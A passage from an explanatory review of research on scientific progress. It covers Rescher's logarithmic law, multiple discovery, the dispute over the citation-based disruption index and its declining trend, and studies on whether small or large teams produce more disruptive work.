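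Both lists show the total number of advances rising steeply with industrialisation, and advances per head of population declining in recent times. Cowen and Southwood find healthy totals and disappointing rates per person in many other measures too, but they do not treat the rate per person as the only true measure of progress. A discovery can benefit everyone at once, so a society with more people and the same number of discoveries is no worse off. The rate per researcher is the relevant one, however, for estimating what an additional researcher contributes. That rate must have fallen faster than Huebner's rate per head, because the number of scientists has grown faster than the population.

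These lists are least reliable for recent years. Cowen and Southwood place the peak in Huebner's data in the 1960s, but a historian writing around 2000 could not yet know which discoveries of the 1990s would matter, so some decline at the end would appear in any case. Cowen and Southwood also suspect that headcounts exaggerate the fall in output per researcher. Many people counted as researchers spend much of their time on teaching and administration, and scientists' wages have not dropped as they might have if each scientist achieved so much less.

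Approvals of new drugs have no yearly limit either, and Bloom and colleagues found that they too have lagged far behind research effort. Most new drugs are useful results rather than breakthroughs, but the comparison at least shows that the cap on prizes does not explain the whole pattern.

### Rescher's logarithmic law

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a rule for this pattern in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. In his view, the number of first-rate results grows only with the logarithm of the total number of results:

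F = k × log Q

Here Q is the total number of results a field has produced so far, F is the number of first-rate results among them, and k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in Q therefore adds the same number of first-rate results. According to Sobkowicz's summary, Rescher thought that plenty remains to discover, but that each further fundamental advance takes exponentially more resources.

If the number of first-rate results in a field is 10 times the base-10 logarithm of its total results, the first 1,000 results include 30 first-rate ones. The next 9,000 add 10 more, and the 90,000 after that add another 10. If the total doubles every fifteen years, it grows tenfold in about fifty years, so the field gets about one first-rate result every five years. That rate stays constant while the yearly output of ordinary results keeps growing.

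A sudden expansion has a different effect, bringing a burst of breakthroughs and then a long slowdown. Suppose this field has 100,000 results when its staff grows a thousandfold overnight and then stays at that size, with each person as productive as before. Over the next ten years it would produce about 27 first-rate results instead of 2, but about 17 of them would come in the first year. The law describes a field that uses up its accessible discoveries. It leaves out the duplication penalty because it counts results, not researchers. If the new staff mostly repeated each other's work, Q would grow by less than a thousand times its usual amount, and even the first year would produce fewer first-rate results.

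The best support for the law is Collison and Nielsen's conclusion that top breakthroughs seemed to arrive at a constant rate while science grew exponentially, which matches the law's main prediction. But the Nobel rules hold the number of prizes constant whatever scientists do, so only the ratings count as evidence, and ratings of winners cannot establish that the relationship is logarithmic. Price had guessed at a similar rule for a field's standing, without data. Sobkowicz writes that recent studies have validated Rescher's predictions, and this is a fair description of the evidence on the rising cost of progress. But the studies of chips, crops and drugs by Bloom and colleagues do not count first-rate results, so they cannot test the formula itself.

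Historians' lists of discoveries fit Rescher's law poorly. Under the law, steady exponential growth in science gives a steady number of first-rate results per decade, but both lists show the number accelerating for much of the industrial era. A defender could reasonably reply that thousands of entries cannot all be first-rate, but this makes the law very hard to test, because anyone can raise the standard until few enough discoveries remain. Limited attention could also produce a steady count. If textbooks have room for only a few great discoveries per generation, scientists will remember only a few, however many there were.

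### When several people find the same thing

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) concluded that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators work on the problem. He thought that independent discovery by several people, which he called a multiple, was the normal case, and that a discovery with a single author would usually have been a multiple if that person hadn't published first. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that the way scientists race for priority suggests they believe this too.

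If Merton was right, adding scientists mostly makes discoveries happen sooner. Suppose a problem is ready to be solved and one person working alone would take sixty years on average. The first solution would take an average of thirty years with two people working independently, six with ten, and three with twenty. The second person saves thirty years, while the last ten together save three. If the necessary instrument or earlier theory does not exist yet, adding people saves no time.

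Suppose the number of people who would independently make each possible discovery in some period varies by chance around an average of one, following a Poisson distribution. Then 37 percent of the possible discoveries are not made, 37 percent are made once, and 26 percent are made two or more times. With five times as many scientists, the average rises to five, and fewer than 1 percent are not made. The larger workforce makes only about 1.6 times as many different discoveries, most of them several times over.

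Li and colleagues tested Merton's idea with citation data. They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a high score on the disruption index. For each paper, they identified its predecessor, the work in its reference list that other papers cite most. In their view, a highly disruptive paper replaces its predecessor as the standard treatment of the same problem, so papers that replace the same predecessor count as multiples. Turing's paper and one by Alonzo Church, for instance, both reformulated Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of proof. As a check, Li and colleagues found that disruptive papers and their predecessors shared a field 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for random pairs.

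The data do not establish their conclusion that breakthroughs are multiple and inevitable. Two papers that replace the same predecessor may report different discoveries, or may not be independent. One of their main examples is the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick proposed a double helix in 1953, as did Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had relied on Franklin's X-ray data.

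Li and colleagues also found that multiples do not follow a Poisson distribution. A few problems attract a great many discoverers and most attract few, and the same is true of three other collections, including Merton's 264 historical cases and Simonton's 1,434. This uneven distribution weakens Merton's main claim, although Li and colleagues think it corrects only his mathematics. If scientists crowd around some problems, they probably leave more of the others unsolved than a Poisson distribution would predict. Additional researchers could then make discoveries that no one else would have made, provided they avoided the crowded problems.

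Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, looked for multiples more directly. They trained a model on the citation network to describe each paper with two lists of numbers, one for the earlier work behind it and one for the later work that builds on it. If two papers have nearly the same second list, later researchers used them in nearly the same way. In American Physical Society journals, Kim and colleagues found 18,417 pairs of same-year papers that matched most closely on this measure.

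They then checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations by hand. Thirty-four were independent discoveries whose authors mentioned their rivals, 30 were parts of a discovery that the same authors had spread over several papers, and 16 were neither. This check gives much better evidence of independence than a shared predecessor does, but it does not show how common multiples are in physics, because the method picks out papers that resemble each other.

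Their work also exposes a problem for Li and colleagues: a search limited to high disruption scores would miss one of the clearest cases of simultaneous discovery in modern physics. In November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle on the same day. Their papers cite each other, and those citations alone turn both papers' disruption scores from positive to negative.

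### The case for rare individuals

Merton's argument is strongest for problems that many people already know are important. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* finds that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that researchers expect to be big, and much less common for other ideas. Conceptual breakthroughs are often among these other ideas, because few people can see there is anything to look for before the new concept exists.

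*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) describes "unlocking ideas" that set off simultaneous discoveries. Bernhard Riemann outlined a plan for proving the prime number theorem in 1859, and two mathematicians completed separate proofs in 1896. In 2005 a new method broke a long stalemate over gaps between prime numbers, and in 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard independently made large advances with it. In both cases, several people could take the later step once somebody had taken the earlier one. Having more mathematicians might have shortened the 37 years between Riemann's plan and the proofs without producing the plan any sooner.

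Other results have no obvious second discoverer. A doctoral student proved one theorem about colouring networks in 1998, and Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof was very unlikely because only a small, well-coordinated group knew how to use the difficult machinery it needed. Ideas can also go unused. Camille Jordan published most of what is now called the O'Nan-Scott theorem in 1870, and two mathematicians rediscovered it in 1979, when a larger theory had made it useful.

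General relativity is perhaps the best evidence that conceptual breakthroughs depend on rare individuals. Einstein explained his approach to David Hilbert and his colleagues in the summer of 1915, and that November Hilbert arrived at nearly the same final equations as Einstein. The two nearly tied on the last mathematical step, but the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time was Einstein's. Natural selection is strong evidence on the other side, because it was as deep a conceptual change as any in biology and Wallace reached it independently of Darwin.

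Kuhn also questioned how historians recognise multiples. In a passage that Whitty quotes, he denied that several people had simultaneously discovered the conservation of energy. He said they had found different experimental and conceptual pieces, which others soon combined into one theory. Calling all of them discoverers of energy conservation makes the discovery look more inevitable than it was. Kuhn's account also suggests a more useful role for a large workforce, since different people supplied different pieces.

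Merton argued that genius and social causes both have a place in explaining discovery. He described a great scientist as someone who makes many discoveries that would otherwise have needed many other people. On this view, a large enough workforce could replace an Einstein, but only if enough of its members worked on the right problems. When few people are working on a problem, adding more raises the chance of a discovery almost in proportion to their number. For example, if an average of 0.1 people would find a concept within a decade, the Poisson calculation gives it about a 10 percent chance of being found, and doubling the number of people who look for it independently raises that to 18 percent.

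## Whether papers have become less disruptive

Prizes and historians' lists cover a few thousand discoveries. The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, gives a score to almost any paper or patent that later authors cite, so researchers can use it to compare tens of millions of works. For a given paper, the focal paper, the formula is:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

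N_F is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references. N_R is the number that cite at least one of the focal paper's references but not the paper itself.

Suppose 60 later papers cite only the focal paper, 40 cite it together with one of its references, and 100 cite only its references. Then D = (60 − 40) / 200 = 0.1. The score is positive, meaning that the paper is more disruptive than developing, because most of the papers that cite it don't cite its references. The 100 papers that cite only its references bring the score closer to zero but cannot change its sign. Many studies count only citations from the first five years after publication, so that older and newer papers have the same amount of time to be cited.

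### What citations can show

A high score indicates disruption only if later authors left out the older references because the new paper had made them unnecessary. They may instead have never read the older work, or a journal may have limited the length of their reference lists. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that nobody knows which citations reflect a real intellectual connection, so nobody knows how much of a disruption score is noise.

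In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) show that a high score can mean little. A paper cited only three times can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references and the third cites at least one. They also reanalysed data from a study of ageing scientists and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers scoring above zero, at 57.5 and 56 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for China. One explanation they offer is that scientists in small research systems replace internationally known references with local ones, which raises the score without any new idea.

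The score contains some information about breakthroughs but is not a reliable measure of them. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, compared papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs with the rest of the literature. A random Nobel-winning paper had a 73 percent chance of outscoring a random ordinary paper, and a paper behind a Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, had a 79 percent chance. But for the journal *Science*'s breakthroughs of the year, the chance was only 26 percent, so they usually scored lower than ordinary papers.

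### A falling average and a steady count

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (*Nature*, 2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their main results came from about 22 million papers in Web of Science and 2.9 million American patents. According to Sobkowicz, the average score fell by about 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010 and about 80 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010.

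Park, Leahey and Funk also reported that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly steady while the total grew, which they called the "conservation" of such work. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies that Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile, lists a similar result from Li and others (2025). They found that the number of highly disruptive papers was stable over six decades in a collection of 41 million.

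The steady number of highly disruptive papers matters more than the falling average score for judging whether more scientists produce more breakthroughs. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, but the number of highly disruptive papers stays at 20 a year. The average score falls, but the field has lost no disruptive papers, and the additional 9,000 papers may contain many useful results. A falling average could therefore mean only that scientists now publish more ordinary work. The steady count is more discouraging, because ten times as many papers brought no additional disruptive ones.

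This pattern would fit Rescher's law and the flat ratings that Collison and Nielsen found. The additional researchers could still have contributed, because if disruptive ideas became harder to find, the count might have fallen without them. Data from a long period of steady growth cannot separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems, which is also the difficulty in estimating the exponents in the idea production function.

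The result also depends on what counts as highly disruptive, because only the number of papers scoring well above zero stayed the same. In the same 41 million papers, the share scoring above zero fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020. If the literature grew by 5 percent a year, it would have become almost fifteen times larger over that period, and the number of papers scoring above zero would have risen about sixfold.

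### Records without references

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argues that most of the fall comes from faulty database records. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't identify later papers that cite those references, so N_B and N_R are both zero. The formula becomes N_F divided by N_F, which gives any paper with at least one citation the maximum score of 1. The paper in the example above would go from 0.1 to 1 if a database lost its reference list.

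A few such records have a large effect on the average. Suppose ordinary papers score 0.02 on average. If 10 percent of records lack references, the overall average is about 0.12. If better record-keeping reduces that share to 2 percent, the average falls by two-thirds, to about 0.04, even though no paper has become less disruptive.

Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with a disruption score of exactly 1 in the Web of Science data. A bug in plotting software had left these papers out of the charts of the score distribution, but Park, Leahey and Funk had included them when calculating the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the fall in the average score almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

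Holst and colleagues looked for the source of the perfect scores in SciSciNet, an open database. It listed no references for 97 percent of the papers with a score of 1, and such papers became rarer over time. The researchers then checked the original documents for 100 of these papers and 100 similar patents, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that SciSciNet is a poor guide to the data they used. About a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could check were not research, and the sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides. They found 48 of the 100 checked papers in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references of 45, and the other three were not part of their study. They also object to removing every work without references, because some important papers have none,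 such as the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement.

These are good reasons to distrust SciSciNet, but the Web of Science averages are fragile too. About 4.3 percent of the papers there score exactly 1, which adds 0.043 to the average. Park and colleagues report an average score of 0.040. If both figures describe the same papers, the rest average about zero.

The most important part of the reply is a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of time while holding other factors constant. Holst and colleagues had added a variable that marks works without references. When Park and colleagues ran this model on their own data, the score still fell between 1945 and 2010, by 0.155 for patents and by 0.082 for papers. The fall for papers is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. Park and colleagues add that the regression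 in Holst and colleagues' supplement also shows a statistically significant fall for both papers and patents, that this contradicts the critics' main claim, and that the critics never discuss it.

Statistical significance shows only that the fall is unlikely to be zero, and with millions of papers even a tiny fall would be significant. The estimated fall of 0.082 is more informative, but it is hard to say how large that is in practice. According to Park and colleagues, a rise of that size would take a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. It would move a paper that far because most papers cluster tightly on a scale that runs from −1 to +1.

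*Nature* published the exchange on 12 August 2026, almost three years after Holst and colleagues first submitted their criticism. The published version has a milder title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, but Vincent Ginis, who led the work, still says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel. He adds that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) published a reply the same day, and Park's business school, INSEAD, quotes him as saying that the decline is "still there and it is large".

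Part of the disagreement is about which data each side used. The Economist reports that Holst's team claims to have reconstructed the Web of Science analysis, while Funk says they did it improperly. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Web of Science's licence prevented Park and colleagues from sharing all their data. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, take no side and note that Holst and colleagues have since posted a further reply online.

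Both teams may be partly right. Records without references could account for most of the decline originally reported, with a smaller decline remaining. But neither team's correction for those records removes the effect of reference lists growing longer.

### Longer reference lists

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) argues that citation inflation would lower the score over time even with perfect records. Citation inflation is the growth in citations as scientists publish more papers and list more references in each. The total number of citations doubles about every 13.6 years. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

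Their main argument is that as reference lists lengthen, N_R grows relative to the other two terms in the formula's denominator, which moves the score towards zero. The number of papers that cite the focal paper, N_F + N_B, grows roughly in line with the number of papers published. N_R grows faster, in line with the number of papers multiplied by the number of references in each. If N_R in the earlier example tripled to 300, the score would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, although the focal paper's own citations had not changed. Petersen and colleagues compare two papers that are identical except that one cites a work with a citation rate typical of the 1980s and the other cites a work with a rate typical of the 2000s. The first scores 0.69 and the second 0.45.

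Longer reference lists also make it more likely that a later paper will cite the focal paper together with one of its references. Suppose 20 of the 60 papers that cited only the focal paper now cite one of its references too. N_F falls to 40 and N_B rises to 60, so with N_R at 300 the score becomes −0.05. In 47 million papers, Huang and Xie found that the average score fell steeply as the number of references increased, became negative at about 11, and levelled off near zero after about 30. They found the same pattern in randomly rearranged citation networks, where no paper can be truly disruptive.

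After adjusting for these effects in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, Petersen and colleagues found a trend too small to matter, with a slight rise after 2005. Wu and colleagues object that the steepest fall came before 1990, and that leaving out papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations may have excluded disruptive work. The objection about dates is fair, since data from 1995 to 2015 cannot show what happened between 1945 and 1990. But the mechanism does not depend on the period, and reference lists were already growing before 1995.

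Lin, Li and Wu (2025) offer another defense of the index in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*. They argue that it mainly reflects whether a paper takes citations away from its most-cited reference, and that the length of the reference list has no effect after accounting for this and for how heavily others cite that reference. This helps explain what the score measures, but it does not remove citation inflation, because the most-cited reference also collects more citations as the literature grows. They recommend using the sign of each score instead of averaging scores. This removes the effect of N_R, which cannot change the sign, but longer reference lists can still move papers from N_F to N_B.

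### Replacing ideas and combining them

One reason to care about disruption is that breakthroughs may depend on it. Many economists think of new ideas as combinations of old ones, so a growing stock of knowledge should offer ever more opportunities. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) argue in *Innovation by Displacement* that breakthroughs more often replace a dominant idea with a better one that does the same job. Their example of a mere combination is a television built into a microwave oven, which would be new but would replace neither appliance.

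In a study of 41 million papers, Li and colleagues found that those with unusual combinations of references tended to have lower disruption scores. Their main example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability. Its seven references, which included work by Gödel, Church and Hilbert, were typical for a young logician. Rather than combining distant fields, Turing took a problem that others in his field were already studying and redefined it in terms of what a machine could do.

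If they are right, additional researchers will produce few breakthroughs by applying accepted ideas to new subjects, even if many combinations remain untried. They would produce more by looking for problems that a dominant idea cannot solve. This view is close to Kuhn's and fits the finding, examined in a later section, that established papers continue to receive attention in large fields.

Li and colleagues also found that new methods tend to score as more disruptive than new theories, and they conclude that methods drive more breakthroughs. But the index may be better at detecting new methods, because scientists who adopt a better laboratory technique have little reason to cite the old one, while those who adopt a new theory often still discuss the theory it replaced. If so, the score would miss many conceptual breakthroughs. The idea that progress means replacement may also suit some fields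 better than others. In *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences*, Newig, Rose and colleagues ask whether progress in the social sciences is cumulative instead.

### What survives the dispute

The 90 percent fall is not a reliable estimate of how much less disruptive science has become, because missing references and longer reference lists both push the trend downwards. *Citations Are Late* (2026) treats the index's sensitivity to such changes as settled. A smaller fall may well be real. Most of the 105 studies in Wu and colleagues' inventory report a fall, but many use the same few databases and versions of the same formula, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

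Evidence that does not use citations is more helpful. One study in the inventory analysed the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential fell to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. This supports a real decline in technology, as does the part of the fall that remained after the correction by Holst and colleagues. The inventory also lists studies of how often firms displace one another, and text-based measures of papers in the social sciences and one branch of computer science. All of these point to a decline. Some of its other examples, such as cars, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, are poor evidence about trends in physics or biology.

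The inventory also includes fields where disruption increased, such as AI research after 2014. The field was expanding quickly at the time, so growth does not always make a field less disruptive. But another study in the inventory found that AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades.

Whether the number of highly disruptive papers has stayed steady is also uncertain, because that finding relies on the same scores. Missing references add false breakthroughs to the early decades, and longer reference lists hide real ones in recent decades, so correcting for both would probably make the count rise over time. Some of that increase might come from obscure papers that scored highly on a handful of citations. If the distribution of scores has stayed the same since 1945, the larger workforce has produced more highly disruptive papers, in proportion to the growth in papers overall.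 If Park, Leahey and Funk are right, it has produced hardly any more. The index cannot yet show which estimate is closer to the truth.

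## Team size and new directions in research

Changing citation habits distort the disruption index less in comparisons of papers from the same period than in comparisons between decades. Several groups have therefore used the index to study whether small or large teams are more likely to open a new direction. Teams have grown along with the workforce, partly because scientists have become more specialised. If large teams are worse at finding new directions, their spread could help explain why breakthroughs have not increased in proportion to the number of scientists. The problem would also be fairly easy to fix, since the same people could work in smaller groups.

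### Small teams and high scores

The claim that small teams are more disruptive comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. The software came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and copying a project to build on it counted as a citation.

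In all three collections, disruption fell with each additional team member. Between teams of 1 and teams of 50, the average disruption rank dropped by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Among single-author papers, 8.6 percent were in the top 5 percent for disruption, compared with 1.4 percent of ten-author papers. Large teams did better on citations, and ten-author papers were about 50 percent more likely than average to be among the most cited.

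Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two famous physics papers that have received similar numbers of citations. A 1987 paper by three authors introduced self-organised criticality, the idea that some systems drift on their own into a state where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of any size. Later papers mostly cite the 1987 paper alone, and it scores 0.86. A 1995 paper reported Bose–Einstein condensation in sodium, a state in which very cold atoms behave like a single quantum object. Later papers nearly always cite the 1995 paper together with earlier work, including the papers by Bose and Einstein behind the prediction of this state, and it scores −0.58.

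The pattern held in every period and in about 90 percent of disciplines. Engineering and computer science were the consistent exceptions. Researchers in these fields publish much of their work as conference papers, which the data did not include, so the study is a poor guide to AI research.

Small teams might score higher because they attract more original people. To check this, Wu and colleagues used the records of 38 million scientists to compare papers by the same author. The score still fell when a scientist worked in a larger team, and they concluded that most of the difference comes from team size itself. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it removes lasting differences between people but the projects may still differ. For example, a scientist may take a strange idea to one trusted colleague and a well-defined measurement to a team of twelve.

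Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. Single authors were more than four times as likely as teams of ten to write papers with unusually old references. Large teams built on recent successes, and other scientists cited their papers sooner. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams need steady funding and success to keep going, so failure threatens them more. Pursuing a neglected idea is therefore riskier for a large team than for a small one.

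However, the work that small teams cite may also raise their scores mechanically. A paper's score tends to be further from zero when few people cite its references, so small teams could get more extreme scores without having better ideas.

### Team size and field size

A field of 10,000 researchers can consist of teams of two or teams of fifty, so a result about team size is not a result about field size. Wu and colleagues found that teams of three or fewer wrote 91 percent of papers in 1954 and only 37 percent in 2014. But in data that Huang and Xie compiled from OpenAlex, an open database of research, the number of papers by such teams rose from about 246,000 in the 1950s to 11.3 million in the 2010s, even though their share halved.

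Some of this 46-fold increase reflects better coverage of recent work. Even so, if the same share of small-team papers had remained highly disruptive, there should now be many times more highly disruptive papers. The growth of large teams alone therefore cannot explain why the number of such papers stayed roughly steady, as Park, Leahey and Funk reported. Papers by small teams must also have become less likely to score highly, whether because science changed or because the index is not comparable across decades.

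These studies also score individual papers, but someone planning a larger workforce needs to know the results per researcher. At the rates Wu and colleagues found, a hundred people who each wrote one paper alone would produce eight or nine highly disruptive papers. If the same people formed ten teams of ten and each team wrote one paper, they would produce about 0.14. This comparison exaggerates the difference because members of large teams usually co-author more papers, but large teams would still need to write much better papers to make up for writing fewer of them.

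Splitting researchers into small teams may not be enough to produce more disruptive research. Wu and colleagues examined 477,702 papers that acknowledged money from major government funders, and found that those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. This may be because reviewers prefer safe projects, applicants propose what they think reviewers want, or teams feel bound to their proposals after a better idea appears. If so, a government could pay for thousands of new small teams and get mostly work that develops existing ideas.

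Small and large teams may also depend on each other. Wu and colleagues followed 2,640 small-team papers that drew little attention at first but were later highly cited, and found that large teams made up a growing share of the teams citing them. They interpret this as large teams developing what small teams began. But large teams were becoming more common everywhere over the same years, so their share would probably have grown anyway.

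### Controls and citation windows

Petersen and colleagues, who argued that longer reference lists lower the index, applied the same argument to teams. Teams and reference lists both grew over the decades, so in a comparison that ignores the lists, the effect of longer lists may look like an effect of larger teams. They cite two well-known biology papers as an example. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA, with two authors and six references, scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome, with more than 200 authors and 452 references, scores −0.017.

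Petersen and colleagues used the same 7.8 million articles as in their analysis of the trend over time. They held the number of references and citations constant and compared each article with others from the same journal and year. With these controls, disruption rose with team size, but the difference between 2 and 25 authors was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they call "at the level of noise". They also objected to Wu and colleagues' ranking of papers by percentile, because scores cluster so tightly that percentiles exaggerate small differences.

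Lingfei Wu, who led the 2019 study, and two co-authors responded in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They point out that Petersen and colleagues counted citations for only five years after publication, whereas work by small teams often takes longer to attract attention. They reproduced the positive result with a five-year window, but when they counted citations over ten years or more, disruption again fell as team size grew. To check that this reversal did not come from comparing different sets of papers, they also scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over both five and twenty years, and the results were nearly identical to those of the first comparison.

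The length of the window clearly matters, but it does not explain the disagreement by itself. The 2019 study, which did not control for references and citations in this comparison, found that larger teams scored lower even over five years. The reversal that Petersen and colleagues found therefore required both a short window and these controls.

### Comparing every plausible model

Christian Leibel and Lutz Bornmann tested how far the answer depends on such choices in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*. They ran 320 statistical models, covering every combination of several versions of the index, citation windows and controls, with and without comparing papers by the same author. They used 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 that had complete reference lists in the database, mostly in biology and medicine.

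In these same papers, disruption fell by 0.024 standard deviations per additional author with the methods of Wu and colleagues, but rose by 0.006 with those of Petersen and colleagues. Of the 320 models, 222 showed a statistically significant fall and 38 a significant rise. Leibel and Bornmann then removed the models they had reason to distrust, which used a five-year window, left out citation counts or did not compare papers by the same author. Of the remaining 60 models, 58 showed a significant fall.

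Across these 60 models, the index fell by an average of 0.0091 standard deviations per additional author. The difference between a team of two and a team of seven is therefore about 5 percent of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.0006 on the index itself. The gap between the median author and an author at the 90th percentile was about six times as large. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive and developing work.

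Their estimate of the average difference on the standard index is the most careful one, and it makes team size look unimportant. It is less informative about breakthroughs, because a small difference between averages can accompany a much larger difference among the few highest-scoring papers. The gap between 8.6 and 1.4 percent in the 2019 study is an example, although that comparison did not control for citations or references.

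Leibel and Bornmann could not decide whether to control for the number of references, so they kept models with and without the control. Leaving it out risks mistaking a long reference list for a lack of new ideas. But a team with a radically new idea may have little earlier work to cite, in which case controlling for references would hide a real difference. The physicist Jorge Hirsch, for example, cited only six works in the paper that introduced the h-index, a widely used measure of a researcher's citations.

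### One reference at a time

Huang and Xie (October 2026) argue that the length of reference lists matters much more. They randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until the lists matched the lengths of those in single-author papers, then recalculated the disruption index. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, thirty years or without limit.

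Random deletion may correct too much. Suppose a ten-author paper loses half its references, including the main work it built on. Later papers that cite both now appear to cite only the ten-author paper, so its score rises, while single-author papers keep all their references. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain, and they say they use it to diagnose the measure, not as evidence of cause.

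Larger teams do not always have longer reference lists. In Huang and Xie's data for the 2000s, single-author papers averaged 33 references and four-author papers averaged 28. This weakens their explanation for the difference in scores between those two groups but does not refute it, because the single-author average may include many papers with very short lists, which tend to have the highest scores.

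Their second method applies the usual formula to each of a paper's references as if the paper had cited nothing else, then averages the results, so a long reference list no longer automatically lowers the score. The average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it rises in all four broad areas of science they examined. However, a note on sampling error in their supplement gives the increase as only 0.019. The standard deviation across individual papers is about 0.15, so the increase is about two-fifths of a standard deviation by the first figures or about one-eighth by the second.

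Huang and Xie used six collections of papers that experts had recognised to check that the measure detects important work. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen recognised paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Recognised papers | Number tested | Standard index | One-reference measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 79% | 94% |
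| Nobel Prize | 468 | 73% | 98% |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 60% | 98% |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 55% | 94% |
| *Physical Review* milestones (physics) | 270 | 40% | 98% |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 26% | 95% |

The one-reference measure is far better at finding papers that experts recognise, but experts also recognise major advances that develop earlier work. A measure could therefore do very well on this test without distinguishing those advances from disruptive breakthroughs.

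### A developing breakthrough

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, argue that the new measure has this fault. They return to the paper on Bose–Einstein condensation in sodium, which reported work that earned a share of a Nobel Prize. Another group had already produced a condensate in rubidium, and the sodium team's condensate was more than a hundred times larger. This was a major advance, but it extended the earlier discovery.

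In their data, the sodium paper scores −0.55 on the standard index and +0.61 on the one-reference measure. Compared only with the rubidium paper, its most-cited reference, it scores −0.59. But it scores +0.89 against a paper on a magnetic trap and +0.96 against one on an optical trap, both much less cited. The one-reference measure weights these comparisons equally, so the minor references outweigh the discovery that the sodium paper extended.

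A highly cited paper will usually get a high average score, because most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. Even if all 100 of those citing papers cite both works, 900 still cite only the new paper, and the score against that reference is (900 − 100) / 1,000 = +0.8. A reference can produce a negative score only if it has more than half as many citations as the paper.

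The one-reference measure therefore partly reflects how much more famous a paper is than the works it cites, which helps explain why it identifies prize-winning papers so easily. Huang and Xie showed that the number of references alone could not identify them. Comparing the measure with the number of citations a paper receives would be a tougher test. They also define a version that gives heavily cited references more weight, which could address part of the criticism, but their main results use equal weights.

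Lin and colleagues found the same problem in a larger sample. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the standard index, and all but one of these scored positive on the new measure. The new measure's advantage shrinks if the standard index is used only to identify important work. When Lin and colleagues ignored the sign of the standard index's scores, the chance that a Nobel paper outscored an ordinary one rose from 78 to 89 percent, compared with 97 percent for the new measure.

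Lin and colleagues then compared papers with equally long reference lists, using 9.4 million articles from 1900 to 2015. Among papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references, those by teams were more likely than those by single authors to be in the 5 percent with the lowest scores, especially if the team had ten or more members. This is good evidence that longer reference lists do not explain why large teams write so many strongly developing papers. To test the 2019 paper's other claim, that small teams disrupt, Lin and colleagues would need to repeat the comparison for the papers with the highest scores.

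### Unsettled points

The two sides still disagree about whether the standard index depends on the length of the reference list. Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend among papers with the same team size. Huang and Xie find that the index falls steeply as the list gets longer, and that about 85 percent of this fall remains when they rearrange the citations at random. Running both analyses on the same papers should show who is right.

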